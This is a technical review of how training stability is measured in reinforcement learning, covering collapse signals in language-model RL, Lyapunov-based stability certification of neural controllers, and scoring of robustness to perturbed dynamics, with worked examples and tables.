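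One such signal is policy entropy, which measures how random the model's choice of the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_w \pi(w)\log \pi(w),$$

where $\pi(w)$ is the probability of token $w$. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time and stops discovering better ones. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a fall from 0.4 to below 0.05 as an early sign of collapse. But a fall is not the only warning. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles several types of media, uses the term "entropy collapse" for a sharp rise as well as a sharp fall. Some decline is also natural as a model becomes more confident, so the speed of the change probably matters more than any fixed threshold.

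Another signal is the divergence between the sampled and the trained policy. For speed, most laboratories use one program to generate answers and a different one to update the model. Even with identical weights, the two calculate slightly different probabilities, often because the first rounds its numbers more coarsely. Zheng and colleagues measure the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}\right],$$

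where $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the sampling program and the training program give to token $y_t$. The divergence is zero if they agree exactly.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters using a 30-billion-parameter model and 4,096 maths problems. When they removed the correction for the gap, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. They also tried a technique that narrowed the gap. It lowered the divergence, but training still collapsed without the correction, so low divergence does not guarantee stability.

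An average can also hide the tokens that start a collapse. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a collapse often begins with a few tokens, or even one, to which the sampling program gives a probability above 0.4 and the training program gives about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differ by around 0.001. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with the larger gap would raise the average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014.

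"KL" on a training chart can also mean the distance between the current policy and an earlier reference version. In one failed run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model was producing almost identical answers to each question. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of several answers, so it had nothing left to learn from, and a penalty term pulled the model back towards its reference version. The distance fell from 0.74 to 0.055 as a result, which looks like a return to normal on a chart.

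The rewards give a more direct measure of collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studies training in which the model's own majority answer serves as the answer key, and records the step at which the accuracy of the reward falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports how much of its peak accuracy a model retains at the end of training. This is simpler than drawdown but can miss a temporary collapse. For example, the learning curve at the start of this section would retain 89% of its peak despite its fall to 30.

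### A study that compares training with a rerun

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure instability by how far a model ends up from the one that training would have produced without a mismatch between the training and inference programs. Since two runs never produce exactly the same model, they first train several models without a mismatch and measure the KL divergence between them. They express deviation relative to this noise floor, so a deviation of 1 means that a model differs from one trained without a mismatch no more than two such models differ from each other.

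They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with three runs of 40 steps per configuration. In one condition the sampling program used reduced precision. In another it kept the weights from the start of training, so that the answers came from an increasingly outdated policy. They compared several corrections. Importance sampling gives each token a weight according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose it. Score centring subtracts the average update that the sampling program's choices would cause. The results at step 40 for the smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, were as follows:

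| Correction | Reduced precision: deviation | Reduced precision: accuracy | Outdated weights: deviation | Outdated weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch. Score centring was enough to deal with reduced precision but not with outdated weights. The researchers attribute this to how the two errors develop. Reduced precision caused a roughly constant error of about 0.02 in each token's log probability. The error from outdated weights grew as the policy moved away from them, and biased updates then moved the policy further away.

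The deviation score should be read alongside accuracy, because a model's accuracy can drop sharply even when its deviation seems close to normal. The model with a deviation of 2.1 solved 32.0% of the test puzzles instead of 46.5%. The study is small, with short runs on one type of puzzle, so its exact numbers may not hold for larger models.

The most useful warning sign in Li, Zhou and Lan's work is the effective sample size, which estimates how much of the data still contributes after importance sampling weights it. It equals $1/\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ as a fraction of the batch, where $\rho$ is a token's weight. If half the tokens have a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0, the effective sample size is one half. On the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, it fell below one half at step 11. The deviation began to rise at the same step and reached 152 times the noise floor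 by step 30. Li, Zhou and Lan used this threshold of one half to decide when to copy the current model weights to the sampling program, which prevented collapses on the larger model. A KL divergence calculated only on text from the sampling program had failed to detect those collapses.

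## How is the stability of the controlled system measured?

A smooth training run can still produce a policy that makes a robot shake, so engineers study the closed loop formed by the policy and the robot. Control theory had measures for such loops long before anyone trained neural networks as controllers, and most of them still apply.

A machine whose state is a single number is enough to show how they work. Let $x$ be the machine's distance from its target, and let it move in steps:

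$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.1x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x \ \text{ with } |u| \le 1$$

Without control, the machine drifts 10% further from the target at each step. The policy pushes back by half the measured distance, but the motor cannot push harder than 1.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

An equilibrium, such as $x = 0$ here, is a state that the closed loop never leaves unless disturbed. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines an equilibrium as stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. If the policy were $u = -0.1x$, the push would exactly cancel the drift and the machine would stay wherever a nudge had left it, so $x = 0$ would be stable but not asymptotically stable. With $u = -0.5x$, the distance to $x = 0$ shrinks by 40% at each step, so $x = 0$ is asymptotically stable.

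Nobody can follow every trajectory of a complicated system for ever, and a Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, define it as a continuous function $V$ with

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x_{\text{next}}) < V(x) \ \text{ for every } x \neq 0.$$

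If such a function exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

For the machine, $V = x^2$ works. While $|x|$ is at most 2, the motor stays within its limit and each step reduces $V$ to 36% of its previous value. Beyond 2 the motor pushes at full strength, so for positive $x$ the next state is $1.1x - 1$, which is closer to the target than $x$ as long as $x$ is below 10. At 10 the drift equals the strongest push, so the machine stays there. Beyond 10 the drift exceeds the strongest push, and the machine moves further from the target with each step.

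The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its target, which here is $|x| < 10$. A claim of stability means little without it, because the equilibrium would still be asymptotically stable if the region were only $|x| < 0.001$. If the machine drifted by 20% per step instead of 10%, the region would shrink to $|x| < 5$ under the same policy.

### Sampling the region and proving it

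The simplest way to estimate the region is to start rollouts from random states and count how many return. With 1,000 starts between −20 and 20, about half would return, which suggests a region about 20 wide, give or take 1.2. This method needs only a simulator, but a rollout can end before the machine has had time to return. A machine that starts at 9.99 is still at 8.8 after 50 steps, so a 50-step test would wrongly count it as a failure.

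Sampling can also miss small regions of starting states from which the system fails. If a million random starts all return, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million starts drawn the same way would fail. The failure rate in use could be much higher if the real system often starts in one of those regions.

A stability proof has to cover every state. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks, warns that a network can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at all sampled points and still violate them elsewhere. To cover every state, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) divides the state space into rectangular cells and calculates an upper bound on $V(x_{\text{next}}) - V(x)$ for each cell. If the bound is negative, $V$ falls on the next step from every state in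 the cell.

These bounds are usually pessimistic, so a failed verification is not evidence of instability. In the example, a machine in the cell from 4 to 5 moves to a point between 3.4 and 4.5. A crude verifier would compare the largest possible new value of $V$, 20.25, with the smallest possible old value, 16, and fail to prove a decrease, although $V$ falls at every point in the cell. For the narrower cell from 4.9 to 5, it would compare 20.25 with 24.01 and prove the decrease.

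Proving that $V$ falls throughout a box is not quite enough to certify the whole box, because a trajectory might leave it while $V$ is still falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore certify only a sublevel set, which contains all states with $V$ below some value $c$ and fits inside the box. Since $V$ cannot rise there, no trajectory can leave the set. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verifies a controller for a levitated iron ball with three state variables. It reports that $V$ also falls in a set larger than the certified region and takes this to mean that the true region is larger. That is plausible, but trajectories might leave the larger set.

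A sampled estimate may be too high or too low, and more rollouts reduce the error. If the model of the system is correct, a certified region is a lower bound on the true region, which may be much bigger. In tests by Ledesma Martin and Pauli on a simulated pendulum, the mean certified area over five training runs rose from 132 to 821 when they extended the verification beyond the original box, although they retrained nothing and the pendulum's stability had not changed.

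Most proofs also leave out a small area around the target, where $V$ changes too little for the verifier to prove that it decreases. Such a proof can show that the system gets close to the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target.

### Speed, margins and smoothness

The region of attraction doesn't show how the system behaves on its way back. If an engineer replaces $u = -0.5x$ with the more aggressive $u = -2x$ and keeps the same motor limit, the function $V = x^2$ still proves stability. The region of attraction is still $|x| < 10$, but the other measures differ greatly. In the table, the machine starts at 0.5, which keeps both policies within the motor's limit.

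| Measure | $u = -0.5x$ | $u = -2x$ | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot: distance past the target, as a share of the starting distance | 0% | 90% | A recording of the response |
| Settling time: steps until the error stays below 5% of its starting value | 6 | 29 | A recording of the response |
| Tracking error: distance from the target, summed over all steps | 1.25 | 5 | The target and the measured output |
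| Gain margin: range of factors by which the push can change | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.05 to 1.05 | A model near the target, or a way to rescale the actions |
| Delay margin: steps by which a measurement can be late | 2 | 0 | A model near the target, or a way to add delay |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent, per step | −0.51 | −0.11 | A model, or a simulator that can restart from almost the same state |
| Smoothness: total change in the action | 0.25 | 19 | A log of the actions |

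To estimate a region by sampling, the tester needs a system they can start from any state, usually a simulator. Certifying a region requires the system's equations, or reliable bounds on them, and the policy's weights.

If something multiplies the push by $g$, such as a stronger motor or a badly calibrated sensor, the next state is $(1.1 - 0.5g)x$. The machine returns to its target only if $1.1 - 0.5g$ is between −1 and 1, so the gain margin is the range of $g$ from 0.2 to 4.2. Below 0.2, the push is too weak to overcome the drift, and above 4.2, it overcorrects by more each time.

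For a delay of $d$ steps, the machine follows $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k - 0.5x_{k-d}$. Its behaviour depends on the roots of

$$z^{d+1} - 1.1z^d + 0.5 = 0,$$

and the loop is stable if every root is smaller than 1 in size. The largest is 0.71 for a delay of one step, 0.95 for two and 1.04 for three, so the loop tolerates two steps but not three. Even the two-step delay does visible damage. After a nudge from 0 to 1, the machine drifts to 1.21 before the first correction arrives, and later swings to −0.89 on the other side.

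These margins ignore the motor's limit, so they describe behaviour near the target. They also assume that only one thing goes wrong. With a one-step delay, the largest factor the loop tolerates falls from 4.2 to 2.

Stability is harder to calculate when the controller is a neural network, because the network's response to an error varies from state to state. An engineer can approximate the network with a linear function near the target, or scale up all its actions in a simulator until the control loop fails. The linear result may not hold far from the target, and the simulation result covers only the starting states tested.

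### High return without stability

A policy that maximises return can still leave the system unstable. Long and colleagues give a simple example from earlier work, in which $x_{\text{next}} = 2x + u$ and the cost per step is $x^2 + u^2$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1/3 or less, the policy that minimises the discounted cost does not stabilise the system.

For instance, at $\gamma = 0.2$ the best policy is about $u = -0.62x$, so the distance from the target grows by 38% per step. The squared distance almost doubles with each step, but the discount makes each step count for only a fifth as much as the one before. Letting the system run away therefore carries a smaller total penalty than stopping it. Researchers often use a discount factor of 0.99, which is easily high enough to stabilize this system, but the threshold depends on the system.

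Long and colleagues also show how conservative a proof can be. The system in this example is stable for $\gamma$ above 1/3, but a standard method based on Lyapunov functions establishes stability only above 0.81. They relax the method by requiring only that a weighted average of $V$ over the next few steps be below its current value, which allows $V$ to rise temporarily. With two steps the threshold drops to 0.62, and with more steps it approaches 1/3.

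Averaging over different environments can also conceal instability. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) uses the PPO algorithm to train a policy that presses a simulated peg against a surface with a chosen force. The stiffness of the surface varies from 1 to 31 between episodes. A stiffer surface produces more force for the same movement, which raises the loop's gain. The machine in the earlier example tolerates a 21-fold range of gains, from 0.2 to 4.2, so a 31-fold range would destabilise it at one end or the other.

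Song and colleagues found unstable trajectories in a policy whose learning curves looked stable and whose reward already penalized abrupt changes in action. They tested the policy on 8,000 trajectories at several points in training. After 9,000 episodes, just under 0.5% of the trajectories ended with an error above 0.4. Most of these were oscillating, and many of the others were drifting away from the target. The share with an error above 0.2 rose from 0.06% at episode 5,000 to 0.85% at episode 9,000. When Song and colleagues added a stability constraint to the training, no trajectory ended with an error above 0.4, and the return was slightly better.

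The drift has a separate cause. Training episodes lasted eight seconds, so training did not reward the policy for keeping the peg in place after that. Song and colleagues noticed the drift because their tests lasted 16 seconds. Testing a policy for longer than its training episodes is an easy precaution, and few other checks would reveal this fault.

The study covers one artificial task, and Song and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in practice. They call the policies locally optimal because training converged to them, but this does not prove that they are.

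### Lyapunov exponents of learned policies

Many robots have no single state to return to. A walking robot repeats a cycle of movements, so researchers often ask instead whether two almost identical starts lead to similar behaviour. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures this:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{|\delta_0|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two states at time $t$. If $\lambda$ is negative, small differences die out, and if it is positive, they grow exponentially. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses $1/\lambda$ as a rough horizon beyond which predictions of the state become meaningless.

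A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as state variables. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, nearby trajectories separate while remaining in a limited part of the state space, and the system is chaotic. A chaotic robot may keep walking, but nobody can predict its exact movements for long.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated the Lyapunov exponents of policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks. They changed each starting state by 0.0001 and tracked the differences between the original and changed trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling the differences every ten steps to keep them small. They repeated this for 20 starting states and three training runs per task.

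On the simple tasks with four state variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the walking and running tasks, which have 18 state variables, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. Dreamer V3 earned 949 out of a possible 1,000 on the two-legged walking task, but its exponent was 0.16 per step. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to about 1 in fewer than 60 steps. The chaos also affected the rewards, as tiny changes to the starting state produced large differences in the return of a SAC policy on the same task.

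Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by penalising Dreamer V3 when its internal model predicted widely different futures. The exponent fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on the standing task, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 on the walking task. It stayed positive on six of the seven tasks.

Young and Pugeault's later method, in *GIFT* (2026), works much better for SAC. It records a trained policy's most successful trajectory and trains the policy further to follow it. For a humanoid walking under SAC, this reduced the exponent from 0.19 to 0.003, while the average reward rose from 920 to 940. PPO's exponent rose slightly on two-legged walking and fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.2 on the other five tasks, so the results do not support the paper's claim of a reduction of about an order of magnitude for PPO as well as SAC.

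The PPO results also show that a policy can move calmly and still perform terribly. Before the extra training, PPO's exponent on humanoid walking was 0.012, far lower than SAC's, but its reward was only 28. After the extra training, the exponent was 0.005 and the reward was 4. Both exponents are positive, so these policies were not strictly stable.

The machine from the start of this section is a clearer example. With $u = -0.11x$ it is asymptotically stable, but it takes 299 steps to remove 95% of an error. With $u = -0.5x + 0.4$ its exponent is as good as before, but it settles at $x = 1$ instead of the target and returns there after every small nudge.

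An exponent also applies only to very small disturbances. It can show that a walking robot recovers from a slight sensor error, but not whether it would recover from a shove.

### Verified neural controllers and their limits

Formal proofs are currently practical only for small systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions for nine simulated systems. As the number of state variables grew, they had to rely on weaker checks:

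| System | State variables | Mean size of region | Strongest check of the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | Proof, in 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Proof, in 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Search for counterexamples |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | A million sampled trajectories |

For the six-variable quadrotor, a program searched for states where $V$ did not decrease and found none. This is a stronger test than random sampling because the program moves towards states where a violation seems likely, but it can still miss one. The only formal proof for this system took 58 hours and showed that trajectories cannot leave a smaller set. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the search found violations, although every sampled trajectory converged. Both results can hold because $V$ can rise briefly on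 a trajectory that still reaches the target.

The sizes in the table are areas or volumes in different units, so they can't be used to rank the systems by stability. Volume also exaggerates progress in higher dimensions. Li, Zhong and colleagues report a region for the six-variable quadrotor over 150,000 times larger than the best previous method's. If the improvement were equal in all directions, the region would be about seven times wider in each.

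Proofs exist for systems with six variables, but only over smaller regions. Long and colleagues certified a region with a volume of 103 for a planar quadrotor modeled in discrete time steps. When they required $V$ to fall only on a weighted average over three steps, the volume rose to 114. For a pendulum, the same change more than doubled the certified area, from 43 to 90. They trained a new controller for each condition, so some of the improvement may come from better controllers.

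Most of these proofs apply to networks that researchers trained specifically for verification. The controllers in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments had only 177 parameters. For policies from standard algorithms such as SAC, Long and colleagues checked their relaxed Lyapunov condition only at sampled states (10,000 for a pendulum and a million for a cart-pole). The condition held at all of them, which is good evidence of stability but not a proof.

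Verifying larger systems is becoming feasible in some cases. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares verification tools on six simulated systems, the largest of which is a robot arm with eight state variables. Individual checks on the arm took from less than a second to more than 12 hours.

Researchers sometimes simplify the system to make a proof easier. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network that approximates them. A proof on this benchmark applies to the approximation, so extending it to the quadrotor would also require bounding the difference between the two.

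For much larger systems, *SCORE* (2026) offers a statistical alternative. It samples states inside a region and uses the most extreme values to estimate the fastest rate at which $V$ could rise. It handles systems with up to 500 dimensions, but its confidence levels depend on assumptions about the sampling and the shape of the function near its maximum. According to the paper, sound certification of high-dimensional systems is still infeasible when their variables all interact.

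Walking robots are therefore well beyond what current verifiers can handle. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning has become the standard way to make humanoids walk, but that nobody has adequately analysed the stability of the resulting policies. They build the reward from a Lyapunov function and prove that the optimal controller for this reward is exponentially stable, meaning that errors shrink at a fixed exponential rate or faster. They checked the theory numerically on small systems, including a cart-pole, and then used the reward to train a humanoid to walk. The proof does not cover the trained controllers, which only approximate the optimal one.

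## How is robustness to changed conditions scored?

Formal proofs of robustness do not yet cover walking robots, so researchers mostly rely on testing. The usual test is a perturbation sweep, in which the tester freezes the policy to stop it learning, changes one condition such as mass, friction, sensor noise or delay, and records the average return at several levels of change. This gives a curve that starts at the nominal return and usually falls as the change gets larger. Turning the curve into a score is harder than running the sweep, because reasonable scoring methods can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

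### Running a sweep

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested simulated robots with different masses and friction coefficients from those in training, and current tests are similar. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) trains a two-legged walker under normal conditions, then scales its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values in steps of 0.1. It reports results from five random seeds and treats values outside 0.8 to 1.2 as unfamiliar conditions.

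Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 test tasks, sort perturbations by whether they alter the policy's observations, its actions or the environment. A perturbation can also change at every step, once per episode or at longer intervals. This matters because a policy may cope well with noise that averages out over many steps but badly with an error that persists. (An adversary can also choose the perturbations, which requires different tests.)

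Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of change. They trained 12 policies for each setting and ran 20 rollouts of each policy per test condition. For PPO on a two-legged walker, observation noise of strength 0.4 cut the average return from 3,724 to 938. Changes of strength 0.4 to mass, wind, friction and gravity, which lasted the whole episode, cut it only to 2,462. The two strengths are in different units, so these results do not prove that observation noise is the greater danger for a real robot.

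A sweep is uninformative if the task is so hard that every policy fails. *GEM* (2026) reports that every method scored close to zero when the researchers changed body masses in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal. The researchers draw no conclusions about the methods from these results.

### Scoring a single curve

Suppose a tester runs two policies at five levels of perturbation, where level 0 is nominal, and gets these average returns:

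| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1,000 | 950 | 800 | 500 | 150 |
| Policy B | 700 | 690 | 670 | 620 | 500 |

Policy A is better under mild perturbations and policy B under severe ones. The common scores disagree about which is more robust:

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return over the five levels | 680 | 636 | A |
| Worst-case return | 150 | 500 | B |
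| CVaR, worst 40% of levels | 325 | 560 | B |
| Fraction of nominal return retained at level 4 | 15% | 71% | B |
| Area under the curve | 2,825 | 2,580 | A |
| Area as a fraction of what the nominal return would give at every level | 0.71 | 0.92 | B |
| Largest tolerated level, if the required return is 600 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Largest tolerated level, if the required return is 750 | 2 | None | A |

The range of the sweep also affects the result. If the tester had stopped at level 2, policy A would have had the better worst case too, 800 against 670, although policy B would still have retained more of its nominal return, 96% against 80%. A worst-case return therefore can't be interpreted without the perturbation budget.

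CVaR averages the scores on a chosen fraction of the levels, starting from the worst. At 20% of these levels it equals the worst case, and at 100% it equals the mean. Policy B scores higher at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so policy A wins only if the score includes every level. Each level's score is itself an average over rollouts, so this version of CVaR can hide unlucky rollouts. To account for them, the tester would have to pool the returns of all the rollouts and average the worst ones.

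The area in the table joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives the first and last levels half the weight of the others. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler version:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma\, \eta_{\sigma_n}(\pi),$$

where $\eta_{\sigma_n}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ at perturbation strength $\sigma_n$, and $\Delta\sigma$ is the distance between strengths. They chose it because a designer may not know how strong the perturbations will be in use. With evenly spaced levels, it is just the mean multiplied by a constant, so it always gives the same ranking as the mean.

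Using this score, they found that no algorithm was the most robust on every task. They also compared seven variants of PPO. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and perturbation, the variants with higher training returns tended to have smaller areas. That is a reason not to choose a policy by its training return alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 20 correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. With seven points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to reach that level.

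### Retention and failure rates

Retention measures the share of its nominal return that a policy keeps under changed conditions, so a policy with a low nominal return can still score well. When Zhao and colleagues varied the walker's physical parameters during training as well as testing, retention at a strength of 0.4 rose from 66% to 72%, but the return at that strength barely changed, from 2,462 to 2,468. Retention improved because the nominal return had dropped from 3,725 to 3,418. Reporting the nominal return beside the percentage would reveal the drop.

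Retention is more useful for finding out which perturbations harm a particular policy. In *RobustRLlib*, a library of algorithms and tests, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model trained to put a battery into a computer mouse by controlling two robot arms from camera images. It retained 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The size of a change to the input poorly predicts how much performance falls. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blurring them but barely reduced performance.

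To measure the largest perturbation a policy tolerates, the tester must choose a minimum acceptable return. *Proximal Reliability Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the task of balancing a pole on a cart and defines success as a return of at least 195. The researchers varied the masses of the cart and pole by up to three standard deviations either side of their means and checked that the controller always reached that return. If a policy fails at perturbation level 2 but passes at level 3, the cautious choice is to report level 1 as the largest it tolerates.

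A failure rate uses the same kind of threshold but counts the individual rollouts that fall below it. Policy A's average of 500 at level 3 could mean that every rollout earned 500, or that half earned 1,000 and the rest crashed immediately and earned nothing. If the required return is 400, the failure rate is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

A policy can also fail in ways that the return does not measure. In one of Chen, Hu and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. Two policies each had a 99.6% success rate at opening the drawer under changed conditions, but one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

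### Normalised scores

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers normalise them before averaging across tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues use

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average return, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed reference returns for the task. For the one-legged hopper, these are −20.27, from a policy that acts at random, and 3,234.3, from an expert policy. A hopper with a return of 2,000 therefore scores 62. The score can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

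Normalising preserves the ranking of policies on a single task if they are all scored with the same references. Scores from papers that use different references are hard to compare. Normalising also fixes a problem with measuring retention on tasks where returns are negative. For Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object to a goal, Chen, Hu and colleagues' references are −146.2 and −23.97. If a policy's return falls from −24 to −48, dividing the raw returns gives a retention of 200%, even though the policy performed worse. The normalised score falls from 100 to 80.

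Chen, Hu and colleagues used normalised scores to compare 20 algorithms under 220 perturbations, grouped into four levels of severity, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On average, algorithms designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level, but only 5.1 points higher at the most severe, where an advantage would be most valuable. The results support using robust methods, although both groups got worse as the perturbations grew.

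An algorithm's purpose also did not reliably predict its strengths. In separate tests on the hopper, a method designed to handle changes in dynamics by varying the robot's physical parameters during training did best when observations or actions arrived late.

### Worst-case return and robust Markov decision processes

Worst-case return has a well-developed theory. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains every version the designer considers possible. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define the worst-case return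 of a policy $\pi$ and the usual goal as

$$\rho^{\pi}_{\mathcal{P}} = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \rho^{\pi}_{P}, \qquad \max_{\pi}\, \rho^{\pi}_{\mathcal{P}},$$

where $\rho^{\pi}_{P}$ is the expected return under transition probabilities $P$. If the five levels in the example were the only possible conditions, policy A would have a worst-case return of 150 and policy B one of 500, so the theory would favour B.

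Finding the best policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm can solve every large problem in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in the others. An algorithm can then work through the states one at a time. For each state, it finds the choice of action that gives the best result under the worst transition probabilities for that state, then updates its estimate of the state's value. It repeats this pass through the states until the values settle.

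This assumption makes the calculation pessimistic. If the hopper is on ice, the floor is slippery throughout the episode, but a rectangular set also allows the floor to be slippery whenever the hopper needs grip and sticky whenever it needs to slide. Researchers have introduced other uncertainty sets to reduce this pessimism, including the r-rectangular set. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that a problem with an r-rectangular set can be solved by expanding the set into a rectangular one. The paper calls this result surprising because r-rectangular sets were meant to be less conservative.

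A sweep has the opposite bias, because it tests only some of the possible conditions. If policy B had a weakness between levels 2 and 3, its true worst case could be far below 500 and the sweep would miss it. If the returns are exact, the true worst case over a range of friction values lies between the worst case for a rectangular set that includes the range and the lowest return in a sweep of that range.

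### Changing two parameters at once

Sweeps that change one parameter at a time miss interactions between parameters. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested two of their strongest policies on the Hopper and Pusher tasks with several perturbations at once, including changes to the robot's mass and motor strength. The combined perturbations lowered scores more than any single one did, and both policies fell below half of their nominal scores.

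Many papers use a heatmap to show the effect of changing two parameters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), for example, plots the average normalised return over ten seeds for different combinations of mass and friction. Such a plot shows whether a policy is more robust to added mass than to reduced friction, but it doesn't give a single number for ranking policies.

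Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, propose a score for such grids called ρ-robustness. The nominal conditions are at the centre of the grid, and ρ is the number of cells from the centre, counting whichever parameter has moved further. The score is the lowest average return among the cells at exactly that distance:

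$$\rho\text{-robustness} = \min_{\max(|i-c|,\,|j-c|)\,=\,\rho} \mathbb{E}\left[R_{i,j}\right],$$

where $R_{i,j}$ is the return in cell $(i,j)$ and $(c,c)$ is the centre. The cells at distance ρ form a square ring. There are eight of them at distance 1 and 40 at distance 5.

Chen, Liu and colleagues used the score to test a modified version of PPO. During training, it searches for nearby states with low estimated value and penalizes sharp changes in those estimates between similar states. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, they multiplied mass and friction by factors between 0.2 and 1.8, on an 11-by-11 grid, and averaged the results over four seeds. With the search radius set to 0.003, the modified version scored 6,985 under nominal conditions and 4,223 at ρ = 5, compared with 6,340 and 4,005 for ordinary PPO. The modified version scored higher at every distance, but most of its advantage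 was already present under nominal conditions, and it retained slightly less of its nominal score (60% against 63%).

The results for balancing a pole on a cart depend heavily on the settings. Chen, Liu and colleagues report improvements over PPO of 66% at ρ = 4 and 60% at ρ = 5, using a different search radius for each. A radius of 0.003 for both would have given improvements of 55% and 60%. With a radius of 0.005, the modified version would have scored 36% lower than PPO at ρ = 5. The jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that four seeds were too few for a precise comparison.

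They also simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with two gaits, bounding and trotting. They varied its friction and the weight on its torso on a 7-by-7 grid, with 25 episodes per cell and gait. The table compares PPO with the penalty strength that they describe as best for each gait:

| Gait and method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding, PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
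| Bounding, modified PPO | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Trotting, PPO | 15.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Trotting, modified PPO | 15.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 11.2 |

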